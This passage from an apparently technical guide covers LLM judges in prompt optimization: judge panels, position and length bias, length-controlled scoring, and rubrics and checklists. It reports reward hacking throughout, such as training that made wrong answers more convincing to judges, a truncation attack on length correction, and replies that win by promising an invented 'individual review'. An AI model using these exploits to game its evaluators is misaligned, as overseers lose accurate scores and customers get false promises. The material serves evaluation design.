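Zhou then made the panel itself the training reward. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73% on average over three runs, while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers at the start and 85% at the end. It had ended at 77% when the smaller Qwen judge supplied the reward. The two tests used different numbers of questions, so the comparison is loose, but training to satisfy three judges at once seems to have produced errors that were more convincing to a fourth.

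Like Zhou's single-judge results, these come from weight training on a task where accuracy was kept low. They show what strong optimization pressure can do to a panel, but the size of the effect may not carry over to a prompt search with a few dozen candidates.

### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

Zhou also argues that no ordinary voting rule would have prevented the panel's failure. The argument assumes that wrong answers differ in how plausible they look, that every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and that the judges' verdicts are independent at a given level of plausibility. A voting rule is monotone if changing one judge's verdict from reject to accept can never turn the panel's acceptance into a rejection. Majority votes, unanimity and weighted votes with positive weights are all monotone.

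Under any monotone voting rule, a panel is at least as likely to accept a wrong answer when its judges find the answer more plausible. If three judges each independently accept moderately plausible errors 60% of the time, a majority accepts 65% of them and a unanimous panel accepts 22%. Once a search has found errors that each judge accepts 95% of the time, those rates rise to 99% and 86%. Requiring unanimity therefore delays the failure but doesn't prevent it if the search keeps finding more plausible errors.

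The penalty for disagreement makes the panel's score non-monotone, meaning that raising one judge's score can lower the result. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 give a penalized score of 5, but scores of 5, 5 and 9 give 4.4. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this rule. The rule still has the weakness that Afrin and Shihab identified, because the penalty is zero when every judge gives a wrong answer the same high score.

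The argument assumes that plausibility drives every judge's verdict, so it fails if at least one judge runs a check that a plausible error would not pass. A judge that can look up the shop's procedures would reject "individual review" however well the reply is worded. A judge that runs a program's tests, or works out its own answer before comparing, may also catch plausible errors. Zhou agrees that such a judge would close the gap if it rejected every plausible error that the search can reach.

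The voting rule matters a great deal for such a panel. If approval must be unanimous, one informed judge can block the invented procedure alone. Under majority voting, the other two judges outvote it, and under averaging, scores of 9, 9 and 3 still give a 7. On questions of taste, such as whether a letter sounds warm, judges may have nothing comparable to look up, so it is harder to avoid a panel whose members all respond to the same surface qualities.

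### Where panels help

Averaging a panel's scores reduces errors that only one judge makes. If only one of three judges adds 0.9 points for its own model's phrasing, the mean rises by just 0.3. A preference for certain keywords, like the one Wahi's optimizer exploited, would shrink in the same way if the other judges didn't share it.

Requiring all judges to accept an answer can also remove many false accepts when nothing has yet been optimized against them. Zhou had three models judge wrong programs written by a small Qwen model. Individually, they accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the programs, and they unanimously accepted 16%. If their errors had been independent, they would have unanimously accepted only 7%, so shared errors more than doubled the panel's false accepts, but the panel still accepted fewer wrong programs than its strictest member. Zhou doesn't report how many correct programs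 the panel rejected.

Older work on reward models also supports using panels under optimization. Afrin and Shihab cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who compared combining scores by the mean, the minimum and a penalty for uncertainty. They found that cautious rules can substantially reduce overoptimization, especially when the training labels are noisy. Afrin and Shihab also cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that groups of reward models held up better when the models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied groups shared some failures that optimization could exploit.

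Eisenstein and colleagues' result suggests caution about panels built from a single model. Asking the same model three times, or giving it three personas, produces judges with identical training, so all three probably share any preference built into the weights.

None of these experiments put a panel inside a prompt optimizer, which uses the judges' comments as well as their scores. Conflicting comments may lead the optimizer to avoid edits that only one judge favors. But if all three judges praise the offer of "individual review", their comments steer the optimizer toward it more strongly than a single judge's would.

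### Rotating the judges, and what each option costs

A developer can rotate three judges, using one per round, instead of consulting all three every time. A prompt that exploits one judge's quirk is then scored by the others before the search ends. The experiments above did not test rotation, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

Rotation should work best against a line in the prompt that one judge rewards and the others penalize, since a later round can then remove it. If the line doesn't affect the other judges' scores, it can stay in the prompt. If all three judges share an error, they reward it in every round, as a fixed panel would.

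Rotation also means that scores from different rounds can't be compared. If a lenient judge gave the leading prompt 8.1 and a stricter judge gives its challenger 7.8, the challenger may well be better. The new judge has to rescore the leader's stored replies before choosing between the two prompts.

Suppose the shop's search runs for ten rounds and tries two new prompts per round on 50 questions each, which makes 1,000 replies.

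| Arrangement | Judge calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1,000 | The search can exploit all of its errors |
| Three judges on every reply | 3,000 | Shared errors remain |
| Nine judges on every reply | 9,000 | Shared errors remain, and the added judges contribute little |
| Three judges in rotation, with the leader rescored | 1,450 | Harmless-looking quirks can persist, as can shared errors |
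| One judge, with two more for the least certain fifth | 1,400 | Confident errors never reach the other judges |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, since three small models can be cheaper than one large one. Going from three judges to nine triples the cost and, at the correlation Kohli measured, raises the effective number of independent judges from 1.7 to 2.2. The shop would probably gain more by keeping three judges, giving one of them the returns manual and letting that judge veto any reply that contradicts the manual.

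## Position bias and order swapping in pairwise judging

A pairwise judge reads two outputs in sequence, and many judges have a position bias, favouring either the first or the second regardless of content. Developers can correct this bias without a second model or human labels because they can change the order of the outputs.

### A bonus for first place

The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. Let d be the difference in quality between replies A and B as the judge perceives it, and b the bonus for standing first:

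log-odds that A wins when A stands first = d + b

log-odds that A wins when A stands second = d − b

The average of the two log-odds is d, and half their difference is b. Suppose A is slightly better, with d = 0.3, and the judge's bonus for the first position is b = 0.8. When A stands first, the log-odds are 1.1 and A wins with probability 0.75. When A stands second, they are −0.5 and A wins with probability 0.38. Averaging 1.1 and −0.5 gives 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57.

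*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that judging both orders separates preference from position bias in a version of this model that also allows ties. Judging one order gives only their sum, d + b, so log-odds of 1.1 could equally come from a clearly better reply and an unbiased judge. The proof uses the judge's probabilities, but most judges return only a verdict, so in practice both have to be estimated from many swapped pairs.

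### What the bias does to a loop

Suppose the shop's code always puts the new prompt's reply first. An edit that doesn't change the quality of the replies (d = 0) then wins 69% of the time, and an edit that makes them worse by 0.5 still wins 57% of the time.

Testing on more questions makes this worse. Say the loop compares the prompts on 50 questions and keeps the new one if it wins at least 26. The table gives the approximate chance of acceptance under the simple model.

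| Position of the new prompt's reply | Edit that changes nothing | Real gain of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | over 99% | over 99% |
| Always second | under 1% | 3% |
| First for 25 questions, second for 25 | 44% | 80% |

Putting the new reply second keeps out empty edits, but also small improvements. Balancing the order removes the position bias, but almost half of the empty edits still pass by chance. Requiring a wider margin, such as 32 wins out of 50, reduces the share of empty edits that pass to about 2%, but then only about 15% of the edits with a real gain of 0.3 pass.

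### Correcting for order

The common corrections differ in cost and in how they treat small differences. These are the results for one pair with a bonus of 0.8, assuming that the judge's two verdicts are independent:

| Treatment | Judge calls | No difference (d = 0) | Small gain (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | wins 50% | wins 56% |
| Both orders, contradictions counted as ties | 2 | wins 21%, loses 21%, ties 57% | wins 28%, loses 16%, ties 56% |
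| Both orders, log-odds averaged | 2 | 0, or 50% | 0.3, or 57% |

Randomizing the order requires no extra judge calls, but it only turns the bias into noise, and a strong bias can still hide a small gain. With a bonus of 2, the reply with the small gain wins only 53% of the time. Alternating the order is slightly better than flipping a coin, which could put the new reply first on 30 of the 50 questions. PrefPO, the pairwise optimizer from Singhal and colleagues, draws both of its prompts at random, which should keep new prompts from always appearing first.

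Counting contradictions as ties removes position bias from the remaining verdicts. The chance that A wins in both orders, divided by the chance that B does, is e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d), which does not depend on the position bonus b, so a larger bonus only produces more ties.

For the same number of judge calls, though, swapping is no more precise than alternating the order. If a tie counts as half a win, 50 questions judged in both orders estimate the win rate as precisely as 100 questions judged once with the order balanced, or less precisely if the edit helps more on some questions than others. But the 100 questions need more replies from the task model, so swapping makes sense when questions are scarce or replies are expensive.

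The independence assumption matters most for small gains. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts when asked again, even at a setting that makes its output fairly random. If a judge always gave the same verdict for the same order, swapping the order would change which output it preferred in every pair where the quality difference is smaller than the position bonus. Each of those pairs would count as a tie, so the developer would miss the small gains no matter how many times they repeated the test.

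Averaging each reply's scores across the two orders keeps differences that the tie rule discards. Suppose the judge gives the new reply 9 and the old one 6 when the new one comes first, then 7 and 8 after the swap. The verdicts contradict each other, so the tie rule records no difference, but the new reply wins on average, 8 to 7. This assumes that coming first adds about the same amount to a reply's score each time, which fails near the top of the scale.

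Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that averaging the two probabilities differs from averaging the log-odds. In the running example, the probabilities average 0.56, close to the correct 0.57. With d = 3 and b = 2, they average 0.86, while the corrected probability is 0.95. Averaging probabilities still identifies the right winner, but it understates clear differences and can distort a ranking fitted to many comparisons.

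A developer can also estimate the bonus once and subtract it from every comparison. Suppose the judge compares prompts A with B, B with C, and C with A, always seeing the first-named prompt first. If each prompt has one overall quality, the three quality differences add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. Cai and colleagues prove that such a circle can identify the bonus even if no pair appears in both orders. A search that compares each new prompt only with the current leader, always in one order, never forms a circle, so the developer can't estimate the bonus from the search's own records.

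Cai and colleagues tested this approach on five order-sensitive judges by discarding 95% of the swapped judgments. Rankings that ignored order then predicted human preferences markedly worse, while rankings that adjusted for an estimate of each judge's position bonus stayed stable. The bonus can vary from pair to pair, so a single estimate per judge is still an approximation, whereas judging every pair in both orders cancels the bonus even when it varies.

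However position bias is handled, the judge should be allowed to declare a tie. If a judge must choose and picks A 60% of the time, it may have a real 60–40 preference, or it may find no difference in 80% of cases and prefer A in 12% and B in 8%. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these possibilities. In an optimization loop, a judge without a tie option can't report that an edit changed nothing.

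### Order effects in recent judges

Mikhailov and colleagues had their twelve judges repeat the multilingual comparisons with the two responses swapped. In the position score, a preference for the first response counts as +1, a preference for the second as −1, and a tie as 0.

| Judge | Position score | First place wins in both orders | Second place wins in both orders | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
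| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +0.19 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Average of all twelve | +0.14 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

A judge with a score near zero can still give unstable verdicts. Qwen3-32B has almost no overall lean, yet it changed 32% of its verdicts after the swap. In about a third of those cases the same position won twice, and the rest moved between a winner and a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Rates like these overstate position bias because an unbiased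 judge can also give inconsistent verdicts on close pairs.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible. It was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 across five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. But the test showed each judge two identical responses and allowed ties. A judge that notices the responses are identical will declare a tie, even if position would affect its choice between different responses of similar quality.

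Xu and colleagues found much larger effects when judges had to choose between short factual answers, which they compared in both orders. The estimated first-place bonus was 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.95 for GPT-5.1. At 1.42, the first of two equal answers would win about 80% of the time. Other judges favored the second answer, including DeepSeek-chat at −2.40, while DeepSeek-V4-pro was almost neutral at 0.01. The estimates for the strongest models rest on only one to three sets of 30 answers. Despite their bias, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 identified the five best answers in every set, so an order effect that decides close pairs can leave a ranking intact when the answers clearly differ in quality.

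The direction and degree of position bias can vary between tests of the same model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response in the multilingual comparisons and the second in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bonus of just 0.05 in those tests, but Cai and colleagues list it among the five most order-sensitive of their 21 judges on a set of chatbot conversations. Developers can therefore treat a published figure as a warning about a judge, but they can't use it to correct for the bias on their own task.

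Order affects the verdict most when the two replies are close in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites Shi and colleagues (2024) for this finding, and the simple model predicts it even with a constant bonus. With a bonus of 0.8, swapping two equal replies changes each one's probability of winning by 38 percentage points. If one reply is better by 3, swapping changes those probabilities by only 8 points. A search that makes small edits to an already good prompt produces mostly close pairs, so position bias probably does more harm late in the search than early.

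Position bias also varies with the criterion being judged. In the multilingual study, the average position score was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness. By language, it was +0.20 to +0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and +0.07 to +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The differences between languages are harder to interpret because the English set contains many additional instructions and uses mostly older models' responses. The comparison between criteria doesn't have this problem, since every pair was judged on all five.

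Evidence that swapping improves agreement with people is modest. In Soumik's test on 400 comparisons with human labels, judging both orders and counting contradictions as ties raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Part of the gain may also come from the extra ties, which count as correct wherever the human label is a tie. Ties made up 30% of the human labels in the sample that Cai and colleagues took from the same benchmark.

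### What swapping leaves in place

Order swapping doesn't remove a judge's preference for something in the text, because that preference moves with the text. Suppose the "individual review" reply is worse than the honest one by 0.7, but the judge adds 1.0 for offering a way forward. The judge then favors the "individual review" reply by 0.3. With a first-place bonus of 0.8, its log-odds are 1.1 when it appears first and −0.5 when it appears second, the same as for the reply that really was better. Averaging the log-odds over both orders gives the reply with the invented procedure a 57% chance of winning.

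Xu and colleagues prove that more comparisons of this kind can't expose the error, because the verdicts fit any split between true quality and the judge's bonus for a feature. The same is true of an error that a whole panel shares. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split. The position bonus can be measured because the same text appears in both places. To measure a text preference from comparisons alone, the developer similarly needs versions of a reply that share their content but differ in presentation.

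Judges can still strongly prefer formatting after order swapping. Soumik tested judges on pairs with the same content, one version formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. The preference for formatting, averaged over both positions, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. An optimizer working against such a judge could add "use headings and bullet points" to the prompt and win in both orders.

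### Comparisons or single scores

Scoring each reply separately avoids bias from the order of the replies, but not from the order of items in the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the judge's scores depend on the order in which the rubric lists its possible scores and its criteria. Averaging over several orderings reduces the effect. In an optimization loop, this bias is often less harmful than the bias from a fixed order of replies, because every candidate is scored with the same rubric. It can still hide differences between replies if it pushes most of them towards the same score.

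Single scores suit a broad search because comparing every pair of prompts would take far more judgments, and judging each pair in both orders would double that number. The loop can store the scores and reuse them in later rounds as long as the judge and rubric stay the same. Single scores also fit optimizers such as MIPROv2 and GEPA, which require a number for each example. A win rate against the starting prompt's replies could serve as that number, but it stops separating candidates once they all win nearly every time.

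A pass mark also calls for single scores, because the better of two replies may still be too poor to send to a customer.

Comparisons are more useful when only a few close candidates remain, because single scores can miss small differences. The shop could score each candidate on its own during the search, then compare the last two or three in both orders, with ties allowed. Three finalists would need only six judgments per question.

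## Length bias and length-controlled scoring

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer answers more than people do. The comparison with people matters because longer answers are often better. For example, if one reply only refuses to take back the headphones and another also explains how to claim under the guarantee, the shop's employees would also prefer the second, longer reply.

A raw correlation between length and score can be misleading evidence of length bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges tended to give longer answers to the same question higher scores, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But the answers came from two models, and although one wrote 2.3 times as much as the other, their average scores were within 0.01 of each other. Within a question, the answers that covered more of the grading criteria were both longer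 and better. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the higher scores of long research reports.

### Judges compared with people

In the multilingual study by Mikhailov and colleagues, judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time on average, and human annotators chose it 60.2% of the time on the same pairs. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than the annotators did.

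Soumik isolated length by having a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their size without adding new facts. A judge that always picked the padded version would score 1, and one that always picked the original would score −1. Three judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Preference for longer responses beyond people's, in points | Preference for padding, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +9.9 | +0.44 |
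| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +0.40 |

Claude Sonnet 4 favoured longer responses more than the human annotators did, but slightly disfavoured padding. Perhaps it gives more credit than the annotators did for the extra content in a long response. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together in their pairs, so their figures don't isolate a preference for verbosity. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding in Soumik's test, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have favoured the phrasing as well as the length. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

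In the multilingual study, the judges' length bias depended heavily on how much the responses differed in length. For overall quality, the judges favoured the longer response 9.1 points more than people did when it was at least twice as long, but 0.2 points less than people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%. The gap between judges and people also varied by criterion, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. In Hindi, where annotators chose the longer response 77% of the time, the judges favoured length slightly less than the annotators did.

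When the annotators rated two responses as tied and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. In the close comparisons that are common late in a search, a judge like this would tend to favour the prompt that produces longer replies.

### Predicting the win rate at equal length

The best-known correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length:

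1. Record the judge's preference for each instruction, along with the lengths of both answers.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the preference from the two models' overall difference in quality, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the preference again for every instruction and average the results.

In simplified notation, the regression is:

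P(judge prefers the new answer) = σ(q + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + h)

Here q is the overall quality difference, Δ is the new answer's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge, and h adjusts for the instruction. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very large length difference counts for little more than a large one. With the length term removed:

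length-controlled win rate = average of σ(q + h)

Suppose the shop compares a new prompt with the original one, and the fit gives q = −0.4 and φ = 1. On a question with h = 0 and s = 200, the new reply is 300 characters longer. The length term is tanh(1.5) = 0.91, so the log-odds are 0.51 and the new reply wins with probability 0.62. At equal length the log-odds would be −0.4 and the probability 0.40, so the new prompt was winning because its replies were longer.

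Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a developer could game the score by adding one sentence to the prompt. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for "as much detail as possible" raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. Length control narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Even with length control, the request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%. That gain could come from useful detail or from bias that the regression missed.

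Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covers only 38 models, and the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The voters may also prefer long answers themselves.

This test shows why prompt length and output length need separate treatment. A long prompt, like those TextGrad wrote, can require short replies, while a single added sentence raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 14 points, so limiting prompt length doesn't control length bias.

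### Penalties, caps, matching and instructions

Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The other averages two win rates, one for cases where the new answer is longer and one for cases where it is shorter.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across concise, standard and verbose prompts | Gain from truncation, in points |
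|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of longer and shorter cases | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column describes an attack on the correction. An adversary cuts nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the strong ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. On GPT-4's answers, this turned a 3.7% win rate into 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the result to 12.2%. A prompt optimizer could find the same trick by chance, with an instruction such as "If you are unsure, answer in one line."

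A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per word or token from the judge's score. It is easy to add, but the developer has to guess the right amount. If the shop's judge gives 0.2 undeserved points per 100 words and the penalty subtracts 0.5 for the same length, the search will start deleting useful sentences. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied the strength of a length correction while training a model's weights on mathematics. Answers grew shorter at one end of the range and longer at the other, and no setting produced a large, lasting gain in accuracy. Some length dependence remained after the correction, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect answers, so a single adjustment could not have removed both.

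A hard cap rejects any reply over a set length, say 150 words. It requires no estimate of the judge's bias and keeps replies from growing without limit. But the judge still rewards extra words below the cap, so the search will probably produce replies close to the limit. None of these studies tested a cap inside an optimization loop. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives some idea of what might be lost under a tight cap. Prompting two models for detailed rather than concise answers raised the median length three- to fourfold and also raised scores on a clinical rubric.

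Matching means comparing only replies of similar length. Mikhailov and colleagues' results support this method, since the judges' excess preference disappeared when the lengths were within 25% of each other. But the questions that produce matching replies may be the simplest, and if the new prompt always produces replies twice as long, no pairs are left.

The easiest option is to tell the judge to ignore length. Soumik didn't test that instruction, but he tested a detailed rubric, step-by-step reasoning, order swapping and combinations of these. None reliably reduced length bias across all the models. A developer who adds the instruction should test it on padded replies before relying on it.

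### When the correction meets a search

A regression fitted before the search is based on replies that the optimizer will soon replace. Refitting it each round helps only if the length difference varies between questions. If the optimized prompt adds about 300 characters to every reply, the length term is nearly the same for every question, and the regression can't distinguish it from q, the difference in quality. Because the regression penalizes φ, the length coefficient, it tends to attribute the effect of length to q, so uniform padding could keep much of its undeserved gain. This follows from the formula, but Dubois and colleagues did not test it. Estimating φ from the replies of many different prompts and then holding it fixed would avoid the problem, as long as the judge's preference for length stays the same on the new replies.

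A correction that works on average can also fail when comparing candidates for the same input, as best-of-N selection does. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, addressed this for reward models by removing a direction associated with length from the model's internal activations. In best-of-64 selection on 512 instructions, the average correlation between length and reward among responses to the same instruction fell from 0.10 to 0.04. A separate test on mathematics questions raised the accuracy of the selected answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had been doing little harm there. The method needs access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a judge from another company don't have.

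The same study found that several newer reward models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and the models now sometimes favoured a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Adding a length penalty to such a model would make this bias worse.

Length correction can also lower the scores of responses that are long because they contain useful content. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, adjusted its scores for length, and one model moved six places in the ranking. It warns that the adjustment probably overcorrects, because including a crisis line, a safety plan and a question about access to lethal means makes a response longer. The shop would have the same problem with replies that explain the guarantee.

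Longer answers can also contain more mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as training updated the model's weights. Longer answers met more of the rubric items that require something to be present, but did no better on items that require something to be absent. They also contained more claims, each of which could be false. These are correlations, and the study doesn't claim that length caused the errors.

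### What the search turns to next

Suppose the shop's optimizer has three possible edits. Asking for full explanations adds 1.0 undeserved points, asking for headings adds 0.6 undeserved points, and stating the return deadline correctly adds 0.3 deserved points. Without a length correction, the search chooses the full explanations. A perfect correction removes their undeserved points, but the search then chooses the headings over the correct return deadline.

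Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They produced it by training the weights of a small Llama model against a reward model, subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

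The mechanism is less certain. The search may have favored confident wording because reward models score it higher. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included an expression of doubt. But hedges also use tokens, so a model under pressure to be brief may drop them for that reason alone, and short answers leave less room to work out a fact.

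Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on outputs collected before optimization can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every output, because the damage appears only in the outputs the optimized model writes. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none reported with enough evidence to rule out these failures. The proof concerns weight training, but the check they recommend also suits prompt optimization. A developer can run the search with and without the correction, then compare the final outputs on true quality, length, confidence and agreement with the user.

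After length, formatting is an obvious feature for an optimizer to exploit. Four of Soumik's five judges had a stronger preference for headings and lists than for padding. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the formatting preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but what remains is still large enough to exploit. Style control extends length control to features like these. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms for them to the regression, and Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge reads them. The shop could convert every reply to plain text with a few lines of code, which would remove the reward for headings. Tone is harder to remove, and a regression controls only for the features it includes.

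Some exploits don't involve style. When Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts, the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were cleanly structured but had faulty arithmetic. Monitoring for increases in length would not have caught them, and a length penalty would have favoured them over longer answers.

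## Reference answers, rubrics and checklists

A judge that sees only a question and a reply has to supply its own idea of a good reply, which leaves room for a taste for length or headings. Developers can narrow that room by giving the judge something to check the reply against. Four kinds of support are common, and each fixes something different. For the customer with the opened headphones, they could look like this:

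| Support | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The content of one good reply | "I'm sorry, we only take back opened headphones within 14 days. If yours are faulty, the guarantee still covers them, and you can claim through your account page." |
| Anchored scale | The meaning of each score | 5: correct, with every next step the shop offers. 3: correct, but an available step is missing. 1: wrong, or promises something the shop doesn't offer. |
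| General rubric | The qualities that count for every question | Accuracy, completeness, friendliness, brevity |
| Checklist for this question | The points this reply must cover | Does it say that the 14-day limit has passed? Does it mention the guarantee? |

An anchored scale or a general rubric takes an afternoon to write, although rewriting the rubric produced no gain in one of Wahi's tuning campaigns. Writing a separate reference answer or checklist for every question takes more work, so developers often have a language model draft them.

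### What a reference answer changes

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) kept the judge fixed and varied its input. One test used 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions, and another used 632 news-summary sentences, about half of which contained errors. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Task | What the judge had besides the output | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
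|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | The question | about 17% | 54% |
| | The question and the source passage | 15% | 15% |
| | The question and a reference answer | 12% | 4% |
| News summaries | Nothing | 7% | 80% |
| | The article | 16% | 31% |
| | A reference summary | about 5% | 85% |
| | The article and a reference summary | 7% | 70% |

On factual questions, giving the judge a reference answer lowered false acceptances by about five points and nearly eliminated false rejections. Kumar and colleagues point out that the drop in false rejections is partly mechanical, because a right answer repeats the reference.

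When a judge scored summaries, giving it a correct reference summary along with the article more than doubled its false rejections. A reference is only one of many good summaries, so a true sentence about something it leaves out can look unsupported. The judge seems to have relied on the reference even when it could have checked the article. This result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, but it held in two repeat runs.

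The shop's replies are more like summaries than factual answers. If a reply truthfully mentions a trade-in scheme that the reference omits, the judge may mark it down. It is better to show the judge the returns manual, though the judge may not need all of it. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, kept 98% of its ability to find errors but raised slightly more false alarms.

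A reference can also cause a correct answer to fail because its wording differs. Wahi's judge failed the revenue-target explanation for this reason, and his code had a similar problem with quoted passages. It required the words shared by the model's quotation and the reviewer's to make up at least half of the distinct words in the two combined. If the reviewer marks 40 different words and the model quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, and a correct quotation fails. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports that when a model passes a correct value to a software tool, judges can reject it if the reference names a different value that is equally correct.

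In an optimization loop, such a judge rewards prompts that reproduce the reference's wording. The choice of reference therefore shapes the judge's preferences as well as its standard. *JudgeLM* (2023) found that GPT-4 changed its scores and verdicts on most samples when it received a reference, and suggests swapping references to give a judge different preferences.

Withholding the relevant material from a judge does more damage when a model acts on the judge's comments. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its own answers to tasks with explicit constraints. The first drafts met 84% of the constraints. After revisions guided by a judge that could not see the task, the share fell to 70%, and it fell further with each round. Asking the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. A judge that saw the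 user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much harm as one that saw neither. These loops revised single texts, but a prompt optimizer that reads comments from a judge without the returns manual could get the same kind of bad advice.

### How a checklist becomes a score

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares two ways to write a checklist. In the first, a model extracts the requirements directly from the instruction. In the second, models write answers of varying quality, and another model lists the ways they could fail. Training on the second kind of checklist gave better results on two of three benchmarks and equal results on the third. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model turn each reference answer into 7 to 20 items and label them Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

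The usual score is the weight of the items a reply meets, divided by the total weight:

score = Σ (weight × item met) / Σ weight

Here an item counts 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Using the weights from Gunjal and colleagues, the shop's checklist could score two replies as follows:

| Item | Weight | Reply that offers "individual review" | Short honest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the 14-day limit has passed | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
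| Mentions the guarantee | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to claim under it | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Expresses regret | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Promises nothing outside the returns manual | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Score | 3.6 in total | 2.7/3.6 = 0.75 | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 |

The reply with the invented procedure wins because two easier items make up for the broken promise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and describes an alternative that groups items and gives credit for a group only if every item in it holds. If the first and last items form one group with a weight of 1.9, the reply with the invented procedure drops to 0.47 and the honest reply stays at 0.72.

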